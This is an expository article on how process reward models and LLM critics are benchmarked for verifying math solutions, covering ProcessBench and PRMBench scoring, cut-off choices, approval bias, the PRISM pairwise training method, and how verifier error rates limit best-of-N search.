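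Some published results are hard to explain unless verifiers often report an error in the wrong place. On OlympiadBench, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct located 32.4% of the errors and passed 1.5% of the correct solutions. If it had accepted all the other flawed solutions, it would have approved 67.6% of the flawed solutions and almost none of the correct ones. Much more likely, it reported an error nearly everywhere, often in the wrong place, or sometimes failed to give a usable verdict. For better verifiers, the accuracies don't show whether the model misplaced the remaining errors or accepted those solutions. GPT-4o located 45.2% of the 759 errors in Omni-MATH, so its false-positive rate there could be anything from 0 to 54.8%.

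Settling this requires counting how often the verifier returns −1 for a flawed solution. Zheng and colleagues don't report that count, but it can be computed from the verdicts already used to calculate F1. A separate count for the 521 flawed solutions with right answers would be useful, because checking the final answer can't catch those.

The exact location of an error still matters in guided search. If a verifier flags the error one step late, the search has already kept the mistake, and if it flags a step too early, the search discards a correct beginning. ProcessBench's strict rule therefore suits guided search better than it suits choosing among finished solutions.

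### PRMScore

PRMBench has a label for every step, so Song and colleagues score verdicts on steps and not on whole solutions. They use F1 in its ordinary sense, and they calculate it twice. For the first F1, precision is the share of accepted steps that are correct, and recall is the share of correct steps that the verifier accepts. The "negative F1" swaps the roles: precision is the share of flagged steps that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty steps that the verifier flags. PRMScore is a weighted sum:

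PRMScore = *w*₁ × negative F1 + *w*₂ × F1

Song and colleagues write that they designed the weights to bring out differences between models, but they don't give the values, even in the appendix on their evaluation procedure. The published results fit weights of 0.5 each. For instance, Skywork-PRM-1.5B has an F1 of 88.6 and a negative F1 of 33.6, which average to its PRMScore of 61.1.

Only about 16% of the steps in PRMBench are faulty, so a verifier that accepted every step would have an F1 of about 91 and a negative F1 of 0. If the two are weighted equally, its PRMScore would be about 46, and a coin flip would get about 43. Song and colleagues list random guessing at 50 and conclude that some models do worse than chance. By the arithmetic here, none of the overall scores in their main comparison is below chance, although several are barely above the score for accepting every step.

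Models with the same PRMScore can also make different kinds of errors. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B and MATHMinos-Mistral-7B both score 54.2, but the first accepts 95.0% of correct steps and flags only 13.0% of faulty ones, while the second accepts 72.8% and flags 41.7%. Math-Shepherd flags the most faulty steps of any open PRM (61.1%) but has the lowest overall score among them (47.0), because it also flags nearly half of the correct steps.

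A verifier's detection rate for faulty steps also doesn't convert directly into a detection rate for flawed solutions. Suppose 100 solutions have two faulty steps each. One verifier flags exactly one faulty step in every solution, and another flags both in 50 solutions and neither in the rest. Both catch half of the faulty steps. But if one flagged step is enough to reject a solution, the first verifier accepts no flawed solutions and the second accepts 50.

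A verifier that accepts 95% of correct steps may still reject many correct solutions, because every step has to pass. If its mistakes were independent, it would accept only 0.95¹³, or about 51%, of correct 13-step solutions. Mistakes probably cluster in particular solutions, which would make the true figure higher, but PRMScore doesn't show by how much.

### Where the cut-off goes

A PRM gives each step a numerical score, but both benchmarks require right-or-wrong verdicts, so someone has to choose a cut-off below which a step counts as wrong. On ProcessBench, the verifier's answer is the first step below the cut-off. Raising the cut-off catches more flawed solutions but also rejects more correct ones. A and B could therefore be the same PRM, with a higher cut-off for B.

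Most of the PRMs that Zheng and colleagues tested directly label each step as correct or incorrect. Two PRMs from the company Skywork return scores instead, so the team chose the cut-off with the highest F1 on GSM8K and used it for all four problem sets. These two PRMs were therefore tested on the same GSM8K cases used to choose their cut-off, and their results on the other three sets rely on a cut-off chosen using short, easy problems.

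Zheng and colleagues also tried a separate cut-off for each set. On OlympiadBench, the share of correct solutions that Skywork-PRM-1.5B passed rose from 26.0% to 47.5%, while its error accuracy hardly changed (15.4% to 15.3%). Its F1 rose only from 19.3 to 23.1, because F1 is a harmonic mean and error accuracy stayed low. They call the gain slight, which is fair for F1 but not for the number of correct solutions that the PRM accepts.

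The paper by Song and colleagues seems to contain a more drastic case. In their main results, Skywork-PRM-7B accepts 88.5% of correct steps, flags 42.7% of faulty ones and has a PRMScore of 65.1. In a separate analysis of bias, the same PRM accepts 30.1% of correct steps, flags 79.7% of faulty ones and scores 36.2. They don't explain the discrepancy. A different cut-off would produce this kind of trade-off between accepting correct steps and flagging faulty ones, and here it would move the PRM from near the top of the open PRMs to the bottom.

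Researchers can tune other settings on a benchmark too. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) train PRMs using only the correctness of final answers. A setting they call the temperature controls how far training concentrates on the most suspicious part of a solution. They tried 20 temperatures, kept the one with the best F1 on ProcessBench's MATH problems, and cited Zheng and colleagues' choice of cut-off as precedent. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, their PRM averaged 40.2, against 38.1 for the best competing method. Excluding the MATH problems reduces the lead to about 1 point. Their lead with a smaller Llama model is much larger and remains when those problems are excluded, so tuning doesn't explain the whole result. They also found that higher temperatures hurt performance on GSM8K and helped on the two olympiad sets, so the choice of tuning set affects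 which problems the PRM handles well.

### What goes into the score

Even with a fixed cut-off, researchers have to decide which number to compare with it. This is a real choice for implicit reward models, which have no separate output for scores. Such a model is a language model trained to favour text that leads to right answers, and its score comes from comparing its probabilities with those of a reference model, usually the version from before that training:

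score = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

The constant β sets the scale. A positive score means training has made the text more likely. Because the logarithms add up across words, a researcher can score everything written so far or only the latest step.

The two methods can disagree about the same solution. Suppose the three steps of the fence problem contribute +2.0, −1.5 and +0.3. A standard function (the sigmoid) turns these sums into values between 0 and 1:

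| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything so far | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Latest step only | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the first method accepts the whole solution because the good opening outweighs the mistake in step 2, while the second method finds the mistake. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on ProcessBench in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* and found that scoring only the latest step gave a higher F1 for every implicit reward model they tested. They used latest-step scoring for their main results, although earlier work had scored everything so far. Their comparison of implicit models is fair because they scored them all the same way, but an F1 from one method shouldn't be compared with an F1 from the other. Their own model also does better on the benchmark when they score single steps, even though they trained it to judge everything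 written so far.

A critic model's score can also depend on how many times it judges each solution. Zheng and colleagues ran each open model eight times per solution and took the most common verdict. In the published comparison, QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, averaged 71.5 this way, ahead of GPT-4o at 61.9, but GPT-4o had only one attempt. When QwQ also had one attempt, always choosing the most likely next word, it averaged about 49. Voting may not account for the whole difference, because that way of generating text may suit a reasoning model badly.

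### Ranking without a cut-off

Best-of-N needs no cut-off, because only the order of the scores matters. In their best-of-8 tests, Song and colleagues multiplied the step scores of each solution and kept the solution with the largest product, however low. If A and B are the same PRM with different cut-offs, they will always pick the same solution, even though one accepts three times as many flawed solutions as the other.

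A verifier can even fail the benchmark and still select perfectly. Suppose it gives every correct solution a score between 0.40 and 0.45 and every flawed one a score between 0.10 and 0.35. With a cut-off of 0.5 it rejects everything, so its F1 is 0, yet best-of-N will return a correct solution whenever there is one. Adding 0.12 to every score would lift all the correct solutions above the cut-off and leave all the flawed ones below it, which would repair the F1 without changing a single choice. (This holds for one score per solution. Adding a constant to each step score can change which solution has the largest product, though not which has the highest minimum or last-step score.)

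Conversely, a verifier with an excellent F1 can still fail in best-of-N search. It may accept only one flawed solution in a hundred, but if it gives that solution the highest score, best-of-N will return it.

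## Which errors do verifiers miss?

Verifiers find fewer errors as problems get harder, and how far they fall depends largely on the labels used to train them. In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared verifiers on ProcessBench, with average F1 scores between 26.6 and 87.9. Here is a selection:

| Verifier | Average F1 | Errors located, GSM8K (%) | Errors located, Omni-MATH (%) | Correct solutions passed, Omni-MATH (%) |
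|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (critic) | 87.9 | 88.9 | 74.8 | 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 78.7 | 64.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 72.0 | 55.2 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o (critic) | 61.9 | 70.0 | 45.2 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 53.1 | 29.8 | 86.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 32.4 | 14.2 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 28.9 | 46.4 | 4.0 | 95.0 |

Even the top scorer, o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, failed to locate the error in a quarter of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. The last two PRMs were trained on Math-Shepherd, a dataset whose step labels are Monte Carlo estimates, and they located almost none of the errors in Omni-MATH.

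To isolate the effect of the labels, Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on different data. It averaged 56.5 with 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K, 40.1 with 860,000 samples that had Monte Carlo labels, and 46.5 when a language model labelled those same 860,000 samples. The Monte Carlo version was the best of the three on GSM8K (74.0), but on OlympiadBench it located only 12.7% of the errors and passed only 41.3% of the correct solutions. Monte Carlo labels come from a model that tries to complete the solution from each step, and on an olympiad problem that model can easily fail after a correct step or reach the right answer after a wrong one. For the two PRMs they released, Zhang and colleagues therefore kept a training sample only if the Monte Carlo labels and the language-model judge agreed on where the error was. In an earlier trial, this filter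 had removed about 60% of the data.

PRMs of this size have improved little since. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, still call Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B the strongest PRM at its scale. They trained it further on planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or pushing boxes across a grid, in which a program can check whether each move is legal and leads towards the goal. Its average F1 barely changed, from 73.5 to 73.6, but it became stricter. On Omni-MATH, it located 57.6% of the errors (up from 55.2%) and passed 78.8% of the correct solutions (down from 83.0%). The puzzles helped weaker PRMs much more, raising the average F1 of a Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd from 30.4 to 44.0.

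ProcessBench clearly still separates PRMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but it may no longer separate the strongest critics well. The published rates imply that o1-mini located about 1,780 of the 2,221 errors and wrongly rejected only about 60 of the 1,179 correct solutions. That left roughly 500 cases where better models could improve, and some of those labels are probably debatable, since the experts often disagreed at first about where an error was. Pisano and Navigli compared only PRMs, so their results can't show how well the benchmark separates the strongest critics. But reasoning models have improved so much at mathematics since o1-mini that the best of them may well have similar scores near the top.

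### Wrong steps that lead to right answers

Of the flawed solutions in ProcessBench, 521 end in the right answer. Zhang and colleagues tested eleven PRMs on these alone, and averaged each PRM's results over the four problem sets. Only their own two new PRMs located more than half of the errors. That average gives the seven GSM8K cases as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH, so the table below also shows the share of all 521. Its last two columns compare the 94 MATH cases with right answers to the 500 flawed MATH solutions with wrong answers. (The pooled shares and the last column are calculations from the published rates.)

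| PRM | Average of four sets (%) | All 521 cases (%) | MATH, right answer (%) | MATH, wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 58.1 | 66 | 76.6 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 53.9 | 56 | 68.1 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 38.2 | 33 | 50.0 | 48 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 27.8 | 17 | 26.6 | 47 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.9 | 14 | 12.8 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 3.8 | 4 | 9.6 | 21 |

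For the first three PRMs, a right answer made no noticeable difference on MATH. Skywork-PRM-7B and the Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd, however, located errors only about half as often when the answer was right. So a right answer doesn't make an error intrinsically harder to find, but some PRMs are much worse at finding it. (On the two olympiad sets the gap is mostly smaller, because the weak PRMs locate few errors of any kind there.)

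The 3-by-6 garden, whose area and perimeter are both 18, shows how Monte Carlo labels could produce this weakness. A model that takes over after the area step will multiply 18 by 5 dollars and reach the right answer. If all eight completions do this, the Monte Carlo estimate for the area step is 1. When Zhang and colleagues turned such estimates into yes-or-no labels, they counted a step as correct if even one of eight completions reached the right answer. They used this rule because every stricter one they tried produced a worse PRM.

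A PRM trained this way learns to score the area step as correct. The two PRMs in the table that share a Qwen base fit this account. The one trained on human labels located 33% of the 521 errors, while the one trained on Math-Shepherd labels located 4%. Skywork has not disclosed how it trained its PRM, according to Pisano and Navigli. But Skywork-PRM-7B and Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B both often give their lowest score to the final step, which contains the answer. A PRM that mostly scores the answer is unlikely to flag a flawed solution when the answer is right.

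Jia and colleagues make the general objection that a Monte Carlo score measures what happens after a step and gives little information about the step itself. Their alternative scores a solution by its weakest step, which seems better suited to catching such errors, but it also learns from final answers. In training, it would therefore treat every step of the flawed 3-by-6 solution as correct. Any method that learns from final answers needs some other source of information about the steps to avoid this problem. It is hard to tell whether newer PRMs do better on the 521 cases, because Pisano and Navigli pool those cases with the other errors in their ProcessBench results.

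### Circular arguments, missing conditions and early mistakes

In the 2025 comparison on PRMBench by Song and colleagues, people had an overall PRMScore of 83.8. The best model, an experimental reasoning version of Gemini 2.0, had 68.8, and so did o1-mini, though on only 394 of the 6,216 cases. The best PRM was close behind:

| Category | People | Gemini 2.0 (reasoning) | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Average of 14 open PRMs |
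|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps | 80.2 | 68.5 | 50.4 | 50.5 |
| Circular logic | 81.7 | 63.8 | 58.8 | 52.9 |
| Conflict with established facts | 84.8 | 72.9 | 73.7 | 61.5 |
| Contradictory steps | 85.0 | 71.3 | 71.1 | 58.1 |
| Rule from another domain | 81.3 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 56.3 |
| Overconfident false claim | 86.1 | 71.8 | 78.6 | 64.2 |
| Missing condition | 81.6 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 54.4 |
| Subtle trap | 82.1 | 65.7 | 71.2 | 59.5 |
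| Correct alternative solution | 96.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 95.3 |
| Overall | 83.8 | 68.8 | 68.2 | 57.7 |

A verifier that accepted every step would score between 42 and 47 in each of the first eight categories, under the equal weights that Li and colleagues state for their own use of PRMScore. The average PRM is therefore not far above that baseline. The near-perfect scores in the ninth category mean little, because it contains no errors. The small model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 100 there and 52.6 overall.

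The low scores on circular arguments and missing conditions are more worrying than those on redundant steps, which aren't wrong. In a solution with a circular argument or a missing condition, every sentence can be true by itself, so the verifier has to notice what the solution never established. It can check an overconfident false claim directly. Gemini 2.0's score fell from 72.9 on conflicts with established facts to 60.3 on missing conditions, while people's scores fell only from 84.8 to 81.6.

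An alternative explanation for the low scores on circular logic and missing conditions is the position of the error. The first faulty step comes on average at about step 5 in the circular cases and step 6 in the cases with missing conditions, but at step 11 in the overconfident ones. Song and colleagues found that PRMs such as Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B detect late errors better than early ones, so they would be expected to score lower on categories with early errors, whatever the type of error. But general models from OpenAI and Google detected errors about equally well at every position and still scored low on circular logic and missing conditions, so position can't fully explain the results.

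Socratic-PRMBench has the same problem in a more severe form: error type and position vary together, so the benchmark can't show which of the two causes the difficulty. In May 2025, Li and colleagues reported scores of 75.7 for the best critic model, o3-mini, and 68.0 for the best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. That PRM averaged about 79 on errors in combining results but only 57 on errors in breaking a problem into parts. Li and colleagues suggest that PRM training data contain too few examples of the second kind. Position could also explain the gap, because errors in breaking up a problem first appear at step 3 on average and errors in combining results at step 7, and both o3-mini and the PRM tend to report the first error later than it occurs.

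The critic model QwQ-32B scored 96.7 when the final conclusion didn't follow from the earlier ones, but 58.7 when the last stage included an unnecessary conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same gap. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models rely on surface patterns. The models may equally have processed the solution correctly and not classified the unnecessary conclusion as an error.

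Pisano and Navigli offer some evidence that training can help with badly set-up problems. They read 100 cases and concluded that PRMs trained on planning puzzles were better at flagging invalid assumptions and unjustified restrictions, as well as calculation errors. Every move in a planning puzzle has explicit conditions, and they suspect that learning to check these helps PRMs check other kinds of reasoning. Their reading was informal, but it is consistent with a modest gain on PRMBench, where their version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 67.5, up from 65.5.

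### When in doubt, accept

Most verifiers err on the side of approval. Song and colleagues report that ReasonEval-7B judged 95.5% of the correct steps in PRMBench correctly but only 21.2% of the wrong ones, so it let nearly four in five wrong steps through. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, add figures for newer PRMs, and Li and colleagues measured the same two rates on Socratic-PRMBench:

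| Benchmark | Verifier | Correct steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 | 21.2 |
| PRMBench | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4 | 30.7 |
| PRMBench | Gemini 2.0 (reasoning) | 89.0 | 49.8 |
| PRMBench | GPT-4o | 82.9 | 58.2 |
| PRMBench | GenPRM-7B | 52.3 | 73.9 |
| Socratic-PRMBench | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 90.8 | 42.9 |
| Socratic-PRMBench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 62.8 |
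| Socratic-PRMBench | o3-mini | 82.6 | 69.0 |
| Socratic-PRMBench | Skywork-PRM-7B | 22.7 | 93.0 |

Many verifiers lean towards acceptance, but not all do. GenPRM-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it judges, leans towards rejection. Skywork-PRM-7B does too here, though its cut-off may be the reason, since Song and colleagues found it lenient in one measurement and severe in another.

The lean toward accepting solutions can become extreme on unfamiliar material. On Pisano and Navigli's planning puzzles, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, whose PRM training covered only mathematics, accepted every correct solution but located only 0.8% of the errors. Performance can also fall in more common subjects. On MR-Ben, a benchmark of flawed solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had an F1 of 55.5 in mathematics but averaged 28.2 across biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic.

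Agrawal and colleagues trace the bias to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, because a solution whose first mistake is in step 8 still contributes seven correct steps. PRMs usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that grows as a score moves away from the step's label. If a PRM can't tell whether a step is correct, it minimises this loss by giving the step a score equal to the overall share of correct steps, about 0.73. With a cut-off of 0.5, the PRM then accepts every step it is unsure about.

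This explanation is plausible for PRMs trained on PRM800K, but it doesn't cover every model in the table. GPT-4o, o3-mini and the Gemini models are general models given only a prompt, and they are also biased towards approval, though less strongly. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the main PRM that Agrawal and colleagues set out to correct, was trained on Zhang and colleagues' filtered data, not on PRM800K. Those data may well be lopsided in the same way, but the 73.1% figure doesn't apply to them.

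### Training on comparisons

The remedy that Agrawal and colleagues propose, called PRISM, trains a PRM on pairs of steps. Each pair consists of a correct and a wrong continuation of the same unfinished solution, and the loss depends only on the difference between their scores:

loss = −log σ(score of the correct step − score of the wrong step)

Here σ is the sigmoid function. Suppose the PRM gives the correct step 0.85 and the wrong one 0.80. Cross-entropy penalizes the 0.80 heavily and pushes it towards 0, although the two steps are already in the right order. The PRISM loss depends only on the gap between the scores and pushes it wider, so the loss wouldn't change if both scores rose by 0.1.

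The existing labels in PRM800K yielded about 26,000 such pairs. Agrawal and colleagues expanded this to about 220,000 in all, without new annotators, by taking a step from later in the same solution and presenting it too early, as a wrong continuation. In the 4-by-6 garden problem, "it costs 100 dollars" would be a wrong second step because the length of the fence is still unknown. The statement is true and on topic, so the PRM can reject it only by checking whether the earlier steps support it. Training starts with pairs the PRM already separates easily and moves on to harder ones.

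The effect on PRMBench was large:

| Version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Wrong steps accepted (%) | Correct steps rejected (%) | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 69.3 | 4.3 | 65.5 |
| Ordinary loss, 132,000 pairs | 67.0 | 6.0 | 65.6 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1 | 7.1 | 67.0 |
| Full PRISM | 47.1 | 12.7 | 68.0 |

The second row is a control because its data were balanced, with one correct and one wrong step in each pair. With the ordinary loss, the PRM still accepted 67.0% of the wrong steps. If an excess of correct steps were the only cause, balanced data should have helped more, unless a bias from earlier training is hard to undo. Comparing steps directly helped more and used less than a tenth of the pairs.

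PRISM did more than make the PRM stricter, which a higher cut-off would also do. Agrawal and colleagues varied the cut-off and found that their version offered a better trade-off between accepting wrong steps and rejecting correct ones. The method also worked on ReasonEval-7B, reducing the share of wrong steps accepted from 78.8% to 61.7%, while the share of correct steps rejected rose to 13.6%.

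The gains were largest where verifiers had been weak. In the last stage of training, the PRMScore was 66.0 for circular logic (up from 55.0) and 62.4 for missing conditions (up from 57.7), but 75.6 for overconfident claims (down from 78.5). That pattern makes sense for a PRM that has learned to reject statements made before anything supports them. Familiarity with the data may also have contributed, because the PRISM pairs come from PRM800K and PRMBench consists of altered PRM800K solutions. Pisano and Navigli excluded every PRM trained on PRM800K from PRMBench because of this overlap. Familiarity can't explain the whole gain, though, since the control with the ordinary loss drew on the same source and barely improved.

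ProcessBench is a more independent test, and PRISM's benefit there is much less clear. Agrawal and colleagues report better F1 scores on both benchmarks in their abstract, but in the appendix the ProcessBench average falls from about 73.0 before PRISM to 72.3 after its third stage. On OlympiadBench, the PRM located 58.5% of the errors, up from 54.6%, but the share of correct solutions it passed fell from 85.5% to 72.6%, a drop of about one in seven. It may have caught more than 58.5% of the flawed solutions, since naming the wrong step earns no credit. Agrawal and colleagues call the rise in wrongly rejected steps marginal, but these rejections add up over a whole solution.

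## Why does selection change the share of flawed solutions?

Researchers choose the mix of correct and flawed solutions in a benchmark, but in a search the mix depends on the generator and the difficulty of the problem. The rule for selecting the final solution then changes the mix again.

### Picking among accepted solutions

Suppose a generator makes N attempts at one problem, the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the search submits one of the accepted solutions at random. If the verifier accepts none, the search submits nothing, which counts as a failure. Iyengar derives the chance of success from three rates, each specific to the problem: the solve rate *p*, the chance that an attempt is correct; the verifier's true-positive rate *t*; and its false-positive rate *f*.

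An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability *a* = *tp*. It is flawed and accepted with probability *f*(1 − *p*). Adding the two gives *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*), the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt of either kind, so a share *a*/*s* of the accepted solutions is correct. The search has something to submit unless the verifier rejects all N attempts, which happens with probability (1 − *s*)^N. A random pick among the accepted solutions favours neither kind, so the two factors multiply:

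success after N samples = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^N)

Drawing more samples raises only the second factor, which approaches 1. The first factor, the precision ceiling, doesn't depend on N. Later accepted solutions are therefore no more likely to be correct than the first, so a search that checks attempts one at a time can stop as soon as the verifier accepts one.

Take the two verifiers with equal F1 scores from the discussion of ProcessBench. A accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of flawed ones (*t* = 0.9, *f* = 0.3), and B accepts 70% and 10% (*t* = 0.7, *f* = 0.1). On a problem that the generator solves one time in five, the formula gives:

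| Samples | At least one correct (coverage) | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 14% |
| 3 | 49% | 34% | 33% |
| 4 | 59% | 38% | 40% |
| 8 | 83% | 42% | 55% |
| 16 | 97% | 43% | 62% |
| Limit | 100% | 43% | 64% |

With up to three samples, A does better because it rejects fewer correct solutions. With four or more, B does better, and A barely improves after eight. Someone who tested both verifiers with only two or three samples would therefore have chosen the worse one for a search with sixteen.

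False positives are generally hard to detect in small trials. Iyengar proves that accepting flawed solutions lowers a verifier's success rate by at most N × *f*, where N is the number of samples. With *f* at 0.1% and ten samples, false positives can lower the success rate by at most one percentage point. With a thousand samples, the bound is 100 points, so it no longer guarantees anything.

### The same error rates on harder problems

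The ceiling is easier to understand as odds. Among accepted solutions, the ratio of correct to flawed ones is

*p*/(1 − *p*) × *t*/*f*

The generator determines the first fraction and the verifier the second. For A, *t*/*f* is 3, and for B it is 7. If half the solutions are correct, the odds before verification are 1 to 1, so A raises them to 3 to 1 and B to 7 to 1. If only one solution in fifty is correct, the odds start at 1 to 49, and the same verifiers raise them to 3 to 49 and 7 to 49:

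| Share of solutions that are correct | Correct among those A accepts | Correct among those B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced test set) | 75% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 43% | 64% |
| 2% | 6% | 12.5% |

On the hardest of these problems, a search with 100 samples has an 87% chance of drawing at least one correct solution. With verifier B, the search still submits a flawed solution seven times out of eight, even though B's error rates are the same as on the balanced test set.

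To reach a 90% ceiling when *p* is 2%, a verifier needs a *t*/*f* of 441. If it accepts 70% of correct solutions, its false-positive rate has to be below 0.16%. A verifier that good would accept only three or four of the 2,221 flawed solutions in ProcessBench, too few to estimate the rate with much confidence.

This limits weak generators more than strong ones, since a lower solve rate means a lower ceiling with the same verifier. A generator with a 20% solve rate and verifier B can't exceed 64%, so it can't match a stronger model that solves the problem 70% of the time on the first attempt. Stroebl and colleagues found this in programming. They used the limited unit tests of HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were correct. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

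The ceiling given by the formula also depends on how "correct" is defined. Suppose 20 of 100 solutions reach the right answer, but only 10 of those have sound reasoning. A verifier accepts 7 of the 10 sound solutions, 5 of the 10 that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and 8 of the 80 with wrong answers. If a solution only needs the right final answer to be correct, 12 of the 20 accepted solutions are correct and the ceiling is 60%. If it also needs sound reasoning, only 7 are correct and the ceiling is 35%. Most experiments on selection in mathematics report the ceiling based on final answers.

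### Many problems at once

The formula assumes that attempts at the same problem are independent, meaning that once *p*, *t* and *f* are known, the result of one attempt doesn't help predict the next. Independent attempts can still repeat the same mistake. If a generator often computes the garden's area instead of its perimeter, and the verifier usually accepts that mistake, then *f* is high for the fence problem and the formula still holds. It does not hold when attempts depend on one another directly, as in guided search, where many candidates share their opening steps. Iyengar also cautions that the model leaves out dependence between duplicate or near-duplicate answers, which could bias its predictions, especially when N is large.

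The three rates apply to a single problem, and averages over many problems can be very misleading. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average solve rate of 27% on a sample of 128 MATH problems. If every problem had that solve rate, ten attempts would produce at least one correct solution 96% of the time. Iyengar calculates from the measured solve rates that the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

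When problems differ in difficulty, solutions accepted after many rejections are also more likely to be flawed. Suppose B checks solutions to 100 easy problems with a solve rate of 50% and 100 hard ones with a solve rate of 2%. On the first attempt, it accepts solutions to about 51 problems, and 29% of those solutions are flawed. B rejects nine attempts and accepts the tenth on only about four problems, nearly all of them hard, and 80% of those accepted solutions are flawed. On any one problem, the tenth attempt is as likely to be correct as the first, but most of the problems that still need a tenth attempt are hard.

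Stroebl and colleagues observed this pattern in code. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) derived a similar result for mathematics. Human checkers judged 28% of the accepted solutions false on problems that needed two attempts, and 49% on problems that needed five to eight.

More sampling never lowers the success rate under this selection rule, but it can do harm if a flawed submission is worse than none, as with a program that has a hidden bug. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a reward of 1, each incorrect one a fixed penalty, and no submission a score of 0. With a penalty of 4, submitting has a positive expected score only when more than 80% of accepted solutions are correct. On a single problem, the number of attempts doesn't affect whether this condition holds. Over a mixture of problems, the first few attempts mostly add solutions to easy problems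 and later attempts mostly add flawed solutions to hard ones, so there is a best number of attempts. In their HumanEval experiment with a penalty of 4, that number was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models, even though sampling itself was not penalized.

### When the highest score wins

Best-of-N submits only the highest-scoring solution, so a flawed solution that barely passes a cut-off does no harm if a correct one scores higher. The result depends on how many of the highest-scoring solutions are correct.

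Iyengar gives a formula for this case too. Let H(*y*) be the share of all the generator's solutions that score below *y*. A solution with score *y* wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability H(*y*)^(N−1). Any of the N attempts could be the winner, and each is correct with probability *p*, so

success with best-of-N = N × *p* × average of H(*y*)^(N−1) over correct solutions

The exponent makes large searches extremely selective. In a search over 1,000 solutions, a solution that outscores 99% of the generator's output has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being selected, while one that outscores 99.9% has a 37% chance. How the verifier ranks solutions below roughly the top 1% therefore has almost no effect on which one is selected.

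This can go very wrong with a verifier that looks excellent. Suppose half of a generator's solutions are correct, and the verifier scores every correct solution above almost all of the flawed ones. The exception is 0.5% of the flawed solutions, which outscore everything else. That is one solution in 400 overall. Best-of-N submits one of them whenever it draws one:

| Samples | One of the high-scoring flawed solutions wins | A correct solution wins |
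|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 75% |
| 8 | 2% | 98% |
| 100 | 22% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 8% |

Accuracy peaks at eight samples and then falls towards zero. With a cut-off just below the scores of the correct solutions, this verifier would accept every correct solution and only 0.5% of the flawed ones. If it also located the errors it caught, its F1 would be 99.7. A random pick among the solutions above that cut-off would be correct 99.5% of the time, however many samples the search drew. Accuracy falls because the search always takes the top-scoring solution, which favours the flawed solutions that the verifier overrates most.

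A benchmark can easily miss such a tail. If the 158 flawed solutions in Hard2Verify were typical of this imaginary generator, there would be a 45% chance that none of them belonged to the 0.5%. ProcessBench, with 2,221 flawed solutions, would contain about eleven, but its F1 would count each as an ordinary missed error, no worse than a flawed solution that scored just above the cut-off. Even if none of the 2,221 belonged to the tail, the tail could still be as large as 0.13% (at the usual 95% confidence level), enough to ruin about half of all searches over 1,000 solutions.

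### The corner of the curve that matters

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) connects the two selection rules through the ROC curve, which plots a scored test's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate at every possible cut-off. A and B could be two points on the same curve. The ratio *t*/*f* is the slope of the line from the origin to each point, which is 3 for A and 7 for B.

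As the cut-off rises, the point moves down the curve towards the origin, where the verifier accepts almost nothing. Dorner and colleagues prove that, as N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the precision ceiling with *t*/*f* replaced by the slope of the curve at the origin. They assume the curve is smooth there. If some correct solutions outscore every flawed one, the limit is 100%. In the tail example, the highest scores all belong to flawed solutions, so the slope at the origin and the limit are both 0.

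By contrast, best-of-two accuracy at a given solve rate depends only on the area under the whole curve. This area equals the chance that a random correct solution outscores a random flawed one. It is 0.995 in the tail example, close to the maximum of 1. A good average over random pairs is therefore weak evidence of how well a verifier will work in a search with many candidates.

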